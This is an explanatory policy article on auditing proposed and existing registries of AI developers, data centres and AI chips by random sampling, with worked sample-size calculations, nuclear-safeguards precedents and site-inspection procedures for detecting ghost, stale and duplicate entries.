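# Checking registries of AI developers and compute owners by sampling

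## The registries and the ways their entries go wrong

A registry is an official list of organisations, sites or machines that a rule requires someone to record or license. States have long kept registries of companies, ships and land. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed similar registries for artificial intelligence, covering the companies that develop the most powerful models, the data centres that house the computers, and the specialised chips in those computers, along with the chips' owners. Most are still proposals. Each entry in a registry describes one company, site or machine and makes claims about it, such as its name, address, owner, quantity or status. A regulator can rely on the registry only as far as these claims match real companies, places and machines. Visiting all of them would cost too much, so auditors check a random sample and use it to estimate how many entries in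 the whole registry are wrong.

A hypothetical registry entry lists Tarn Hill Compute Ltd, 12 Quarry Road, as the owner of 8,000 AI chips in operation. The entry is correct if a company of that name exists, owns 8,000 AI chips and runs them at that address. It is a ghost entry if the company, the site or the chips never existed as described. For example, an auditor who visits the address might find a warehouse that has only ever stored furniture. A ghost entry inflates the national total of computing power, and it is dangerous because it can hide smuggling. If a smuggler names Tarn Hill as the destination for a shipment, the regulator will go on believing that the chips are at Quarry Road while they run in another country.

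An entry is stale if it was once right and no longer is. Tarn Hill might have had all 8,000 chips in March and sold 3,000 of them in September without telling anyone. The regulator would then hold the wrong owner responsible for those 3,000, and in an emergency would call a company that cannot switch them off. Entries can also go stale without a sale or bad faith, because chips fail and technicians replace them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, 36 of Tarn Hill's 8,000 chips would be replaced each year, and a registry that lists serial numbers would be wrong about those 36. An auditor therefore has to decide before the visit how large a mismatch counts as an error.

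An inspector may not know enough about a site's history to tell a ghost from a stale entry. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors alleged that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. An inspector who recognizes the replicas knows that the entry is wrong. The entry is stale if the real servers were once in the building and a ghost if they never were.

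Suppose instead that Tarn Hill files as the owner of the chips and the firm that runs the building files the same chips as their operator. Both filings are honest, but the registry now shows 16,000 chips instead of 8,000. This duplicate inflates any total the regulator computes. It also skews sampling, because an auditor who draws entries at random is about twice as likely to pick those chips as any others. Other entries can be wrong in one detail, such as Quarry Road for Quarry Lane, or 8,000 chips where the clerk meant 800. The wrong street name delays an inspector by an hour, while the extra zero makes the regulator overestimate what the company could build.

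An omission is something that should be in the registry but is not, such as a firm that runs 20,000 chips and has never filed. A regulator who worries about secret training of dangerous models has most to fear from omissions, and a sample of entries cannot reveal them because a missing firm has no entry to draw. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first relied heavily on routine checks of facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald note contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. An authority needs a second list from another source to find what nobody declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes mandatory reporting of compute and would have authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors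 to check whether the reports are complete.

### Chips, data centres and compute thresholds

An AI chip is a high-end processor for the arithmetic that neural networks need in bulk. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images. A server is a computer that holds several AI chips, commonly eight, so Tarn Hill would have about a thousand servers. The servers stand in racks in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and network links. A cluster is a group of many chips joined by fast connections so that they can work on one job.

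A cloud provider rents computing time to customers who may not know where the machines are. One chip can therefore involve a compute owner who bought it, an operator who runs the site, and a user who trains a model on it. These are sometimes the same firm, but an entry that correctly names the owner doesn't show who the user is.

Legislators have mostly used training compute to identify the most powerful models, imposing extra duties on those trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but points out that developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even its release. Compute is a proxy for capability that a developer can estimate in advance. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation,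 while FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish the two because regulators use FLOP to measure a training run and FLOPS to measure a cluster.

The European Union's AI Act places additional obligations on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 and counts the developer's later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A plausible round figure for NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, is 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second at realistic efficiency. At that rate, the 8,000 chips in the invented Tarn Hill entry would perform 3.2 × 10^18 operations a second. They would pass the European threshold after about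 36 days and the New York threshold after just under a year. If there were really only 2,000 chips, the same runs would take about five months and four years. An error in the quantity field can therefore give a wrong picture of which laws the owner or its customers could soon fall under.

### Registration and licensing

Registration requires people to tell the state that a thing exists, but they can carry on once they have filed, whereas licensing requires them to wait for permission, which the state can refuse. This difference matters to an auditor because a licensing office has at least one chance to ask questions before it agrees, while a registration office may just store whatever it receives.

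New York has a registry for developers. The state opened its portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported, and the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have until 1 January 2027 to file. The filing period is therefore still open in December 2026. No large frontier developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the section that creates the duty, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), contains no approval step. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* summarises it. That is not a duty to register, so the filings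 identify some developers but do not provide an official list of all of them.

For compute, the nearest thing to licensing is US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers it, decides whether controlled AI chips can be exported to a given buyer. BIS also approves some foreign data centres in advance as "Data Center Validated End Users", which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Neither arrangement amounts to a registry of where chips are now. Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings give BIS quantities and end users, but that these records show cumulative shipments rather than what is on site today. A filing that was accurate when the chips shipped can be useless a year later. The European Union has a database that operators of larger data centres report to, but its purpose is energy efficiency.

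The United States had a broader reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, which was issued in October 2023 and revoked by a new order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). It covered developers above a compute threshold and cloud providers with clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, a size that Tarn Hill would not approach. Other schemes are proposals. One is a central registry of chips. Another is the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips and had passed a House committee by March 2026. Belfield suggests that regulators might in time approve individual training runs before they start, much as they already do for rocket launches.

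The table compares the registries. Its last column lists the expected causes of outdated entries. These are inferred from how hardware and companies change hands and from the events that require a New York developer to renew its filing, not from errors that auditors have found.

| Registry | What one entry stands for | Who files it | Existing or proposed example | What usually makes it go stale |
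|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their owners | One chip with its serial number, or one batch, and the current owner | Chip makers and sellers at first; each later seller after a transfer | Proposed: a BIS registry of serial numbers and owners, in Avellar and Grunewald | Resale, relocation, replacement of failed chips |
| Data centres | One site, its operator and the chips inside | The operator | Existing: inventory logs and half-yearly reports from Data Center Validated End Users | New or retired hardware, a change of operator, closure |
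| Developers | One company that trains models above a threshold | The company | Existing: New York's list, with filings due by 1 January 2027 | A new name, address or owner; revenue that rises or falls past the legal limit |

### Origin of the chip-registry proposal

The idea of a chip registry is older than the New York and California laws on AI developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one option among many and credits it to two 2023 works, one by Fist and Grunewald and one by Shavit. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an AI chip to a ledger, which auditors would check to detect diversion and work out who was liable. The plan looked feasible to Sastry, Heim and colleagues because so few firms make such chips. They left open how to attach an identifier to a chip cheaply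 without damaging it, and they wanted answers on privacy and on misuse by oppressive governments before anyone built the registry. They also discussed "ghost chips", which a factory makes but never registers. A ghost chip is almost the reverse of a ghost entry, because it exists but is missing from the registry.

A summary written by the research group Convergence Analysis before the 2024 US election set out the idea as a concrete American policy, with registering chips at manufacture as the easy part and reporting every later transfer as the hard part. Registration at manufacture would need the cooperation of two or three vendors, since Nvidia and AMD held over 95 per cent of the market. But the United States had no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them, and would have had to extend its export rules a long way, probably over the objections of allies.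 Without transfer reports, a registry that starts with accurate factory data becomes less accurate with every resale. Convergence Analysis thought the executive branch likely to take an interest in the near future, but in September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described a registry as something BIS could establish.

Belfield, also in 2024, proposed starting with unique identifiers and a registry, with reports from as few as six companies, and then adding random audits, from chip factories to data centres. He argued that auditors need not examine every chip or every seller, because a data centre fit for frontier training needs a great many chips, and random auditing "would probably be enough to catch evidence of diversion". The argument is broadly sound, since a large diversion leaves many bad entries, which a random sample is unlikely to miss entirely. The chance that a particular audit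 catches a diversion depends on how many entries are bad, how many the auditor draws and how often a check exposes a fake.

Later proposals used the registry differently. Al Ramiah and colleagues made it part of a global system for halting large training runs, with supply-chain audits to check it as tax audits check tax returns. Avellar and Grunewald propose a narrower use, in which BIS could pick chips at random from a list of serial numbers and demand to see them at short notice. Because the registry serves partly as the list from which BIS draws its sample, an omission both makes the record incomplete and prevents BIS from ever selecting the missing chip.

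### Complete forms and true entries

An official who receives Tarn Hill's form can check from a desk that every box has an answer, that the address follows the postal format and that somebody signed. These checks show that the form is complete, but not that the registry has no omissions. The ghost version of Tarn Hill would pass them all, because whoever invented the company could fill in every box. The stale version would also pass, as would both duplicate entries if the owner and the operator each filed under their own name.

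Checking whether an entry is true requires evidence that the registrant does not control. Auditors follow the entry to the place, owner or machine it describes, which they call tracing. Some tracing is possible without a visit. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose that a reviewer compare the licence application with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving reports. This would catch a forger who controls only the application. But all the documents can be forged together, and Avellar and Grunewald rate documentary checks low for effectiveness and on-site inspection high. These ratings are their judgement, not the result of a trial, and the alleged replica servers show how even a visit could fail.

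Regulators have so far mostly asked for complete forms. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures in their approaches to compute thresholds. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. New York's statute sets a daily penalty for false information that a developer fails to correct, but the section on disclosure statements does not require the office to look for false information.

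## How many entries to check, and how to draw them

The number of entries an office would need to trace to look for false ones depends on what it wants to learn. If it wants to find at least one false entry, since a single proven case is enough to open an investigation, it may need only a few dozen checks. If it wants to estimate what share of the registry is false, so that it knows how far to trust the national total, a useful estimate usually takes well over a hundred. The arithmetic is standard sampling theory, and the registries in the worked examples are invented.

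### The chance of missing every bad entry

Suppose a registry has 400 entries, 20 of them are bad, and an auditor draws 55 at random without putting any back. The first entry drawn is good with probability 380/400. If it is good, the second is good with probability 379/399, because one good entry has been removed, and so on. Multiplying the 55 fractions gives the chance that the auditor sees only good entries, which is 4.8 per cent. The detection probability is therefore just over 95 per cent.

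For a registry of N entries with D bad ones and a sample of n, the same product has a compact form:

chance of missing all D = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of samples of n entries an auditor could draw from N, and C(N − D, n) is the number of those samples that contain no bad entry. Since every sample is equally likely, the ratio C(N − D, n) / C(N, n) is the chance of drawing a sample with no bad entry.

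An auditor usually needs to work in the other direction, from an accepted risk b of missing all the bad entries to a sample size. A good approximation comes from treating the sample as fixed and dropping the D bad entries into the registry one at a time. The first avoids the sample with probability 1 − n/N, the next with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and the last with probability 1 − n/(N − D + 1). Replacing all these denominators with their middle value, N − (D − 1)/2, turns the product into a simple power. Solving for n then gives:

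n = (1 − b^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2), rounded up

With N = 400, D = 20 and b = 0.05, the first bracket is 0.139 and the second is 390.5, so n is 54.3 and the auditor needs 55 checks. If the registry holds only one bad entry, the formula gives 0.95 × 400, or 380 checks. A more sophisticated random draw would not reduce this number, because a single bad entry falls into the sample with probability n/N.

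The table gives the number of checks for a 95 per cent detection probability.

| Share of entries that are bad | Checks in a registry of 400 | Checks in a registry of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 380 | 1,035 |
| 0.5% | 311 | 556 |
| 1.25% | 180 | 232 |
| 2.5% | 103 | 117 |
| 5% | 55 | 58 |
| 10% | 28 | 29 |

When 5 per cent of the entries are bad, a registry ten times as large needs only three more checks. But rare errors take many checks to find in a registry of any size.

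The auditor does not know D before the audit. In practice D is the smallest number of bad entries that the regulator is unwilling to overlook, so choosing it is a judgement about harm. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sets D at 10,000 smuggled chips, about enough for a large training cluster, out of a million exported. Detecting smuggling on that scale with 90 per cent confidence takes 229 randomly chosen chips, or about 460 a year if the regulator wants that confidence for every six-month period. If the stock were 10 million, 10,000 chips would be 0.1 per cent of it instead of 1 per cent, and the programme would need about 5,000 inspections a year. A smuggler who stayed far below the threshold would probably escape. Someone who took 300 of the million chips would have only about a 13 per cent chance of being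 caught by a year's 460 inspections.

### When a check fails to recognise a bad entry

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every bad entry they check. The chance that an inspector recognises a bad entry is called visit sensitivity. If it is 70 per cent, each bad entry in the sample has a 30 per cent chance of passing as good, and the 55 checks find at least one of the 20 bad entries only 87 per cent of the time. To get back to 95 per cent, the auditor can divide the original sample size by the sensitivity, which gives 55/0.7 = 78.6, or 79 checks. This does not work when there are very few bad entries. If there is only one, checking all 400 entries still gives only a 70 per cent chance of finding it.

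Plant-health inspectors look for pests by opening some of the crates in a shipment, and they have long had to allow for the chance that they will miss pests in the crates they open. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) explains that the international standard for their samples includes "efficacy of detection" among its parameters.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which helped to start the chip-registry idea, uses a similar term in its plan for inspectors to find forbidden training runs. Each chip would save a copy of its part of the model at random moments, on average once every ten days. A chip that worked on a forbidden run for 30 days would hold at least one copy with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. The sample-size formula multiplies the share of chips in the run by this probability. With 10 million chips in the world, each three times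 as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end at 90 per cent confidence would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that means 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. These figures depend on a logging system that was only a proposal.

Dividing by the sensitivity also assumes that inspectors' misses are independent of one another. If one smuggler has staged all 20 sites with the same convincing replicas, an inspector fooled at one will probably be fooled at the others. If the replicas fool every inspector in 30 per cent of such schemes, the detection probability cannot exceed 70 per cent, however many sites the inspectors visit. Better checks would raise that limit.

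### The precedent in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have used this method for decades. The approximation above appears in the IAEA's (1982) technical manual for safeguards inspections, which check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. An inspector at a fuel plant has a list of containers, each with a declared weight, and cannot measure them all. In the manual, D is the number of containers that a diverter would have to empty to obtain a set quantity of material. The inspector needs to find only one of these to detect the diversion.

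In one worked example, a plant stores 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, and the inspector wants to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, and the manual prescribes 470 checks for a 5 per cent risk of missing them all. In another example, a plant stores 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium. A loss of 8 kg would affect about 21 of them, and 48 checks are enough. Both examples use a simpler formula, N(1 − b^(1/D)), which omits the small correction for D and therefore gives larger samples.

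The error is modest. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation saves at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, recalculated the samples for a fuel plant from past inspection data and also found that the approximation gives larger samples than necessary. They also object that the IAEA's method treats all items in a group as alike when they are not. For AI registries, this objection matters more than the oversampling, because data centres differ in size far more than fuel containers of one type do.

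A diverter could also spread the theft across several groups of items. The manual shows that this does not help if the inspector sizes each group's sample as though the whole loss had come from that group. In its example, the inspector checks 994 of a plant's nearly 70,000 items, which fall into seven groups. For several ways of splitting a 1,500 kg theft among the groups, a single group's sample often misses its part, but the chance that all seven miss stays between 4.3 and 4.9 per cent. A separate calculation from game theory, in which the diverter picks the best hiding places and the inspector prepares for the worst, gives almost the same sample sizes. A chip regulator could apply this method country by country. If each country's sample is large enough to detect 10,000 missing chips there, a smuggler gains nothing by taking 2,000 from each of five countries.

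### Estimating the share of bad entries

A regulator that finds one ghost still does not know how many the registry contains. If 4 of the 55 sampled entries are bad, the best estimate is that 7.3 per cent of the registry is bad, or about 29 of the 400 entries. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 18 per cent, or from 8 to 70 entries. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in at least 95 per cent of audits. The range is too wide for a regulator who needs to correct a national total. If about 5 per cent of entries are bad, the regulator needs about 203 checks in a very large registry, or 135 in one of 400, to estimate the share to within three percentage points either way.

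The estimate will also be too low if the auditor misses bad entries. If the auditor's visits identify only 70 per cent of bad entries and never wrongly classify a good entry as bad, the auditor should divide the 7.3 per cent by 0.7, which gives 10.4 per cent.

A registry can still contain bad entries even if a sample finds none. If a share p of a large registry is bad, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". After 55 clean checks, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 5.5 per cent of the entries are bad. If a visit detects only 70 per cent of bad entries, that limit rises to 7.8 per cent. NAPPO gives the same warning about plant inspection, where sampling can never prove that a pest is absent, only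 that infestation is below a stated level at a known confidence.

### Large and small sites

A simple random draw gives a warehouse with 80 chips the same chance of selection as a campus with 80,000. With only 55 draws, the auditor could easily miss most of the sites that hold the bulk of the chips. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the registry into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each.

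Suppose 40 of the 400 entries are large sites and 360 are small. The auditor checks 20 large sites and finds one bad, then checks 40 small sites and finds six bad. The auditor has checked half of the large sites and a ninth of the small ones, so each large site in the sample stands for two and each small site stands for nine. The estimate is 1 × 2 + 6 × 9, or 56 bad entries, which is 14 per cent of the registry. An auditor who forgot the weights and divided 7 by 60 would report 11.7 per cent.

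Another method is to make each site's chance of selection proportional to its size. Suppose the 400 sites declare a million chips between them and the auditor draws 55 sites. Tarn Hill, with 8,000 chips, has a 44 per cent chance of selection (55 × 8,000/1,000,000), and a site with 800 chips has a 4.4 per cent chance. Each site's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. If both sites prove to be ghosts, Tarn Hill stands for 2.3 ghost entries and the smaller site for 23, but each stands for about 18,200 false chips. The method is therefore efficient for correcting a total of computing power, but poor for counting the companies that have filed false entries. Any site with more than about 18,200 chips would have a chance above 100 per cent, so the auditor visits it without a draw.

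This calculation uses the size each registrant declares, so a company that runs 8,000 chips but declares 800 cuts its chance of a visit by 90%. An auditor with access to chip makers' sales records could use those to determine sizes instead.

### Choosing sites, then chips

An inspector visiting Tarn Hill could establish whether the building exists, but couldn't examine all 8,000 chips in an afternoon. In two-stage sampling, inspectors draw a sample of sites, then check a random set of serial numbers from the registry at each one. If 10 per cent of the chips at a site are missing, checking 29 serial numbers gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 29 are present is 0.9^29, or 4.7 per cent. If only one of the 8,000 chips is missing, the inspector needs to check 7,600 for the same chance of finding it.

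Avellar and Grunewald propose random serial-number checks for exported chips. In these checks, as in any two-stage sample, the inspector has to choose the numbers from the list, because an operator who chooses which racks to show can keep the inspector from discovering that any machines are missing.

If the auditor selects sites in proportion to size and then checks the same number of chips at each, every chip in the registry has the same chance of inspection, and the auditor can average the results without further weights. A chip at Tarn Hill has a 44 per cent chance that its site is selected, then a 29 in 8,000 chance that its serial number is drawn. For a chip at the 800-chip site, the chances are 4.4 per cent and 29 in 800. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.16 per cent in both cases.

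Checking 29 chips at each of the 55 sites covers 1,595 chips, but it gives less information than checking 1,595 chips drawn from all over the country, because chips at one site tend to be present or missing together. If a site has either all its chips or none, the inspector learns nothing more by checking the other 28 after the first. Once the inspector checks enough chips per site to catch the shortfall that matters, adding sites is more useful than checking more chips at each one.

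### Drawing the sample

A registrant who learns of a visit weeks ahead can borrow servers, so the selected names have to stay secret until shortly before the inspectors arrive. The draw must also be unpredictable. If an office checks every tenth entry, or always makes its visits in January, a smuggler can file false entries where the office will not look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice and random timing for inspections of AI chips, with random sampling once inspectors are inside. CNAS proposes that BIS draw new serial numbers every two weeks.

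The draw must also be repeatable, because a company that faces a penalty may claim that an official singled it out, and a legislator may suspect that the office dropped a politically awkward site from its list. To address both complaints without giving up secrecy, the office freezes a dated copy of the registry, numbers the entries and generates a long, secret random number, called a seed. It then publishes a hash of the list and a hash of the seed. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original, and nobody can work out the seed from its hash.

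The next day the office feeds the seed and the result of a public lottery into a published random-number program, which prints the sample. After the last visit the office reveals the seed, and a court or an outside auditor with the frozen list can run the program again. Using the lottery result stops an official from trying different seeds until the sample looks convenient, while outsiders can't work out the sample as soon as they see the lottery numbers because the seed is still secret.

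Visited sites should go back into the pool for the next period's draw, or their operators will know they won't be inspected again for a while. An inspector who finds a site hard to reach must not replace it with an easier one, because ghost entries are by nature hard to reach.

### Random and risk-based selection

Many inspectors would rather visit sites where they expect trouble. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site visits too costly for routine use and would reserve them mainly for high-risk exports. The argument is that if a new reseller in a known smuggling hub is twenty times as likely to lose its chips as a large cloud company, visiting the reseller is worth far more than visiting the cloud company.

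Risk-based selection cannot yield an estimate for the whole registry, because the auditor learns nothing about the entries that looked safe. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, the international plant-health standard, classifies targeted sampling as non-statistical. A risk score can also be wrong, particularly if it relies on the registrants' own paperwork. End-use certificates are self-reported, as NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out, and smugglers will not disclose their smuggling on them.

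How well targeted checks work depends heavily on the risk score. Suppose an analyst uses the score to flag 100 entries in the 400-entry registry with 20 bad entries, and the inspectors spend all 55 checks on the flagged group. They are practically certain to find a bad entry if the group contains 16 of them, but if it contains none, they will find nothing and may conclude that the registry is clean. Drawing all 55 at random from the whole registry gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad entry in either case. A mixed plan might put 35 checks in the flagged group and 20 among the other 300 entries, choosing at random within each. Its chance of finding a bad entry is more than 99.9 per cent if the flagged group contains 16 and still 76 per cent if it contains none. Because every entry keeps a known chance of selection, the auditor can also weight the results to estimate the total number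 of bad entries.

A mixed plan seems best for most regulators, provided every group has some chance of selection. CNAS suggests fewer inspections for trusted firms, which fits this requirement. It also suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer as long as that part of the market stays small, but this would leave those purchases with no chance of selection and encourage smugglers to split their orders.

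### The estimate of 70 inspections a month

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026) proposes that importers of chips hire private auditors accredited by BIS. It estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million exported chips would give a 95 per cent probability of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors inspected larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase value. Aarne and Grunewald call this cost an upper bound because they expect competing auditors to find cheaper methods.

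These figures give a rough number of sites if all sites are assumed to be the same size, though this calculation is not Aarne and Grunewald's own. Seventy inspections a month make 420 in six months. If auditors draw a site at random for each visit, and may draw the same one again, a site that averages three visits has a 5 per cent chance of receiving none, because e^(−3) is 0.05. At three visits per site, 420 visits are enough for 140 sites, with about 7,100 chips each. If auditors avoid repeat visits within a month, the same 420 visits are enough for about 178 sites, with the same 5 per cent chance of missing any one of them. The 840 visits a year would cost about $3,000 each.

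A budget of $3,000 per visit is tight but possible. An inspector who makes one visit a week makes about 50 a year, so the programme needs about 17 inspectors, and the budget allows roughly $150,000 a year for each, including salary, travel and all other costs. The number of sites matters more. If the million chips were divided equally among 1,000 sites, the auditors would need to make 500 visits a month, and the cost would rise to about $18 million a year. Audits would still be cheap compared with the chips, at less than 0.04 per cent of the purchase value that the estimate implies. It is less clear that enough inspectors exist. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods, according to Aarne and Grunewald, and has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

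The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that every visit to a site with missing chips exposes the loss. In the reconstruction, 95 per cent is the chance that an inspector visits the site, which equals the chance of detecting a diversion only if that assumption holds. If a visit exposes the loss only 70 per cent of the time, the chance of detection falls to 88 per cent, and restoring it to 95 per cent would take 100 inspections a month.

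The sensitivity also depends on how much is missing. Aarne and Grunewald describe an inspector who counts the servers and picks a few for closer inspection. This would expose an empty building and probably a missing row of racks, but rarely the loss of one chip from a server still in place. If an operator has sold 1 per cent of its chips, an inspector who checks 29 random serial numbers will find a gap only 25 per cent of the time, and the chance of catching that operator within six months drops to about 53 per cent. If every site had lost 1 per cent, the 420 visits would almost certainly expose some of them. The estimate is therefore more believable for large or widespread diversion than for any single chip.

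Nobody has published a measured sensitivity for BIS's own visits that could replace the invented 70 per cent, but there are reasons to doubt that it is close to 100. In a May 2026 audit report, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and that inspectors did not submit the evidence they collected to supervisors for review (OIG 2026). Supervisors therefore had little chance to notice what inspectors had missed.

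## Tracing an entry to a place and an owner

Visit sensitivity depends on what inspectors do at a site and what they learned beforehand. If two inspectors follow different routines, one may pass an entry that the other would fail, and the auditor cannot sensibly combine their results. A written procedure for AI registries could borrow from Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for inspecting exported chips and from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, which sends inspectors to check that its suppliers exist.

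### Before the visit

The office freezes a copy of the registry for the draw, and the date of that copy becomes the reference date for every question in the trace. Suppose the reference date is 1 March, Tarn Hill moves out on 10 March and the inspector comes on 20 March. The entry counts as correct, although the company may now have to report the move. Without a reference date, the sites inspected last would look worst because their occupants had had more time to leave.

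The auditor then splits the entry into separate claims and writes down what would refute each one. An inspector who meets a helpful manager and counts 7,100 chips might otherwise decide on the spot that this is close enough to 8,000. For Tarn Hill, the plan might look like this:

| Claim in the entry | Evidence from outside the company | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The company exists | Company register | No such company on 1 March |
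| It occupies 12 Quarry Road | Land title, then the landlord's copy of the lease | The landlord never let the building to it, or the lease had ended |
| The chips are running | Electricity supplier's account | A load far too small for 8,000 chips |
| The company owns them | Seller's invoice and delivery record | The seller billed someone else, or a later buyer has the chips |
| There are 8,000 | The inspector's own count, with serial-number checks | A count outside a tolerance set in advance, such as 2 per cent |

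The company register is quick to check, but an entry is weak evidence because it shows only that someone filed incorporation papers. Avellar and Grunewald note that some exporters already compare a customer's details with local business registries. They warn that official records are hard to get in some countries and that customers can falsify the copies they provide, so they would have auditors with local expertise do the checking.

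The auditor should ask the land registry directly who owns the building, then ask the owner for the lease and the electricity supplier for the account records. Landlords and suppliers may refuse to disclose a customer's records without permission, so the registration form should include the registrant's consent. A landlord could be colluding with a smuggler, but checking more sources means the smuggler has to recruit more people.

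Ownership is harder to trace than location, because an inspector can see a server but not who owns it. *South Florida Durable Medical Equipment Suppliers*, a 2008 report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes a lawyer who pleaded guilty to Medicare fraud. According to court documents, the lawyer helped sell 67 medical-equipment suppliers to straw purchasers and used legal papers to hide the real buyers. An inspector visiting one of these suppliers could have found an open shop with staff and stock and still not learned who owned it. For chips, the auditor can ask who paid the seller, which lender holds the machines as security and who receives the income from them. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald also propose that exporters collect the names of a buyer's parent companies and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

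### The visit

Avellar and Grunewald would allow both scheduled and unannounced inspections, but they also want the company to send an inventory list, a map of the racks and the names of its representatives beforehand, which would alert it to the visit. A regulator could avoid this problem by collecting these documents at registration and requiring registrants to keep them current. A secure data centre may still need a day's notice to arrange an escort for the inspector, but that would leave the company little time to borrow a thousand servers.

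In its *Update to Site Verification Process* (2010), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told inspectors to look at a business from outside and go in only if they couldn't tell whether it was operating. A later version of the rules, which the nursing-home association WHCA reproduces in *Increase in Medicare Provider Enrollment Site Visit Contractor Activity*, requires inspectors of many kinds of provider to enter and check that the place is open, staffed and apparently working. Inspectors of data centres would need the later rule, because a hall full of servers may look much like a hall full of furniture from the road.

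Inspectors and the companies they visit both need to verify whom they are dealing with. Medicare's inspectors carry photo identification and a letter of authorisation, and a provider can ask a Medicare contractor to confirm that the visit is genuine. Inspectors have at least as much reason to check the people they meet. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant in the alleged Super Micro scheme posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. They recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against the names the company submitted earlier. An inspector could also call the law firm, using a number from a public directory rather than from the person's business card.

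Inside, the inspector picks machines at random and examines their labels and serial-number stickers for tampering. The inspector also tests that the machines work, because a replica that doesn't work but has a perfect label would pass a visual check.

The inspector then has to record enough for someone who was not there to judge the result. CMS requires the date, the time, the visitor's name and a written report of observations, such as an empty room, an eviction notice or another company in the space. Any photographs should carry a date and time stamp. The inspector also signs a declaration, under penalty of perjury, which can serve as evidence at a hearing. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald would add the location to each photograph and attach screenshots of the matching inventory records. Failed visits need the fullest records because they are the ones registrants will dispute.

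A second person should read the file and choose an outcome code without seeing the inspector's conclusion. If the two disagree, a third person decides or the office sends someone back. This guards against an inspector who has spent a day travelling and wants a definite answer, but detecting an invented visit requires a back-check, an independent repeat of the visit.

### Outcome codes

Each trace ends in one of seven outcomes.

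| Outcome | When to use it | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Every tested claim was true on the reference date | Correct |
| Confirmed with wrong details | The company, site and chips are real, but a detail is wrong, such as Quarry Lane for Quarry Road | Correct in the count of ghosts and stale entries; the office fixes the detail |
| Moved | The claims were once true, but the company or chips had gone elsewhere or the chips had a new owner | Stale |
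| Closed | The site once operated as described but had shut | Stale |
| Never there | The company, site or chips never existed as described | Ghost |
| Access refused | The operator or a government stopped the inspection | Unresolved, with a note of who refused |
| Unresolved | The evidence does not settle the question | Unresolved |

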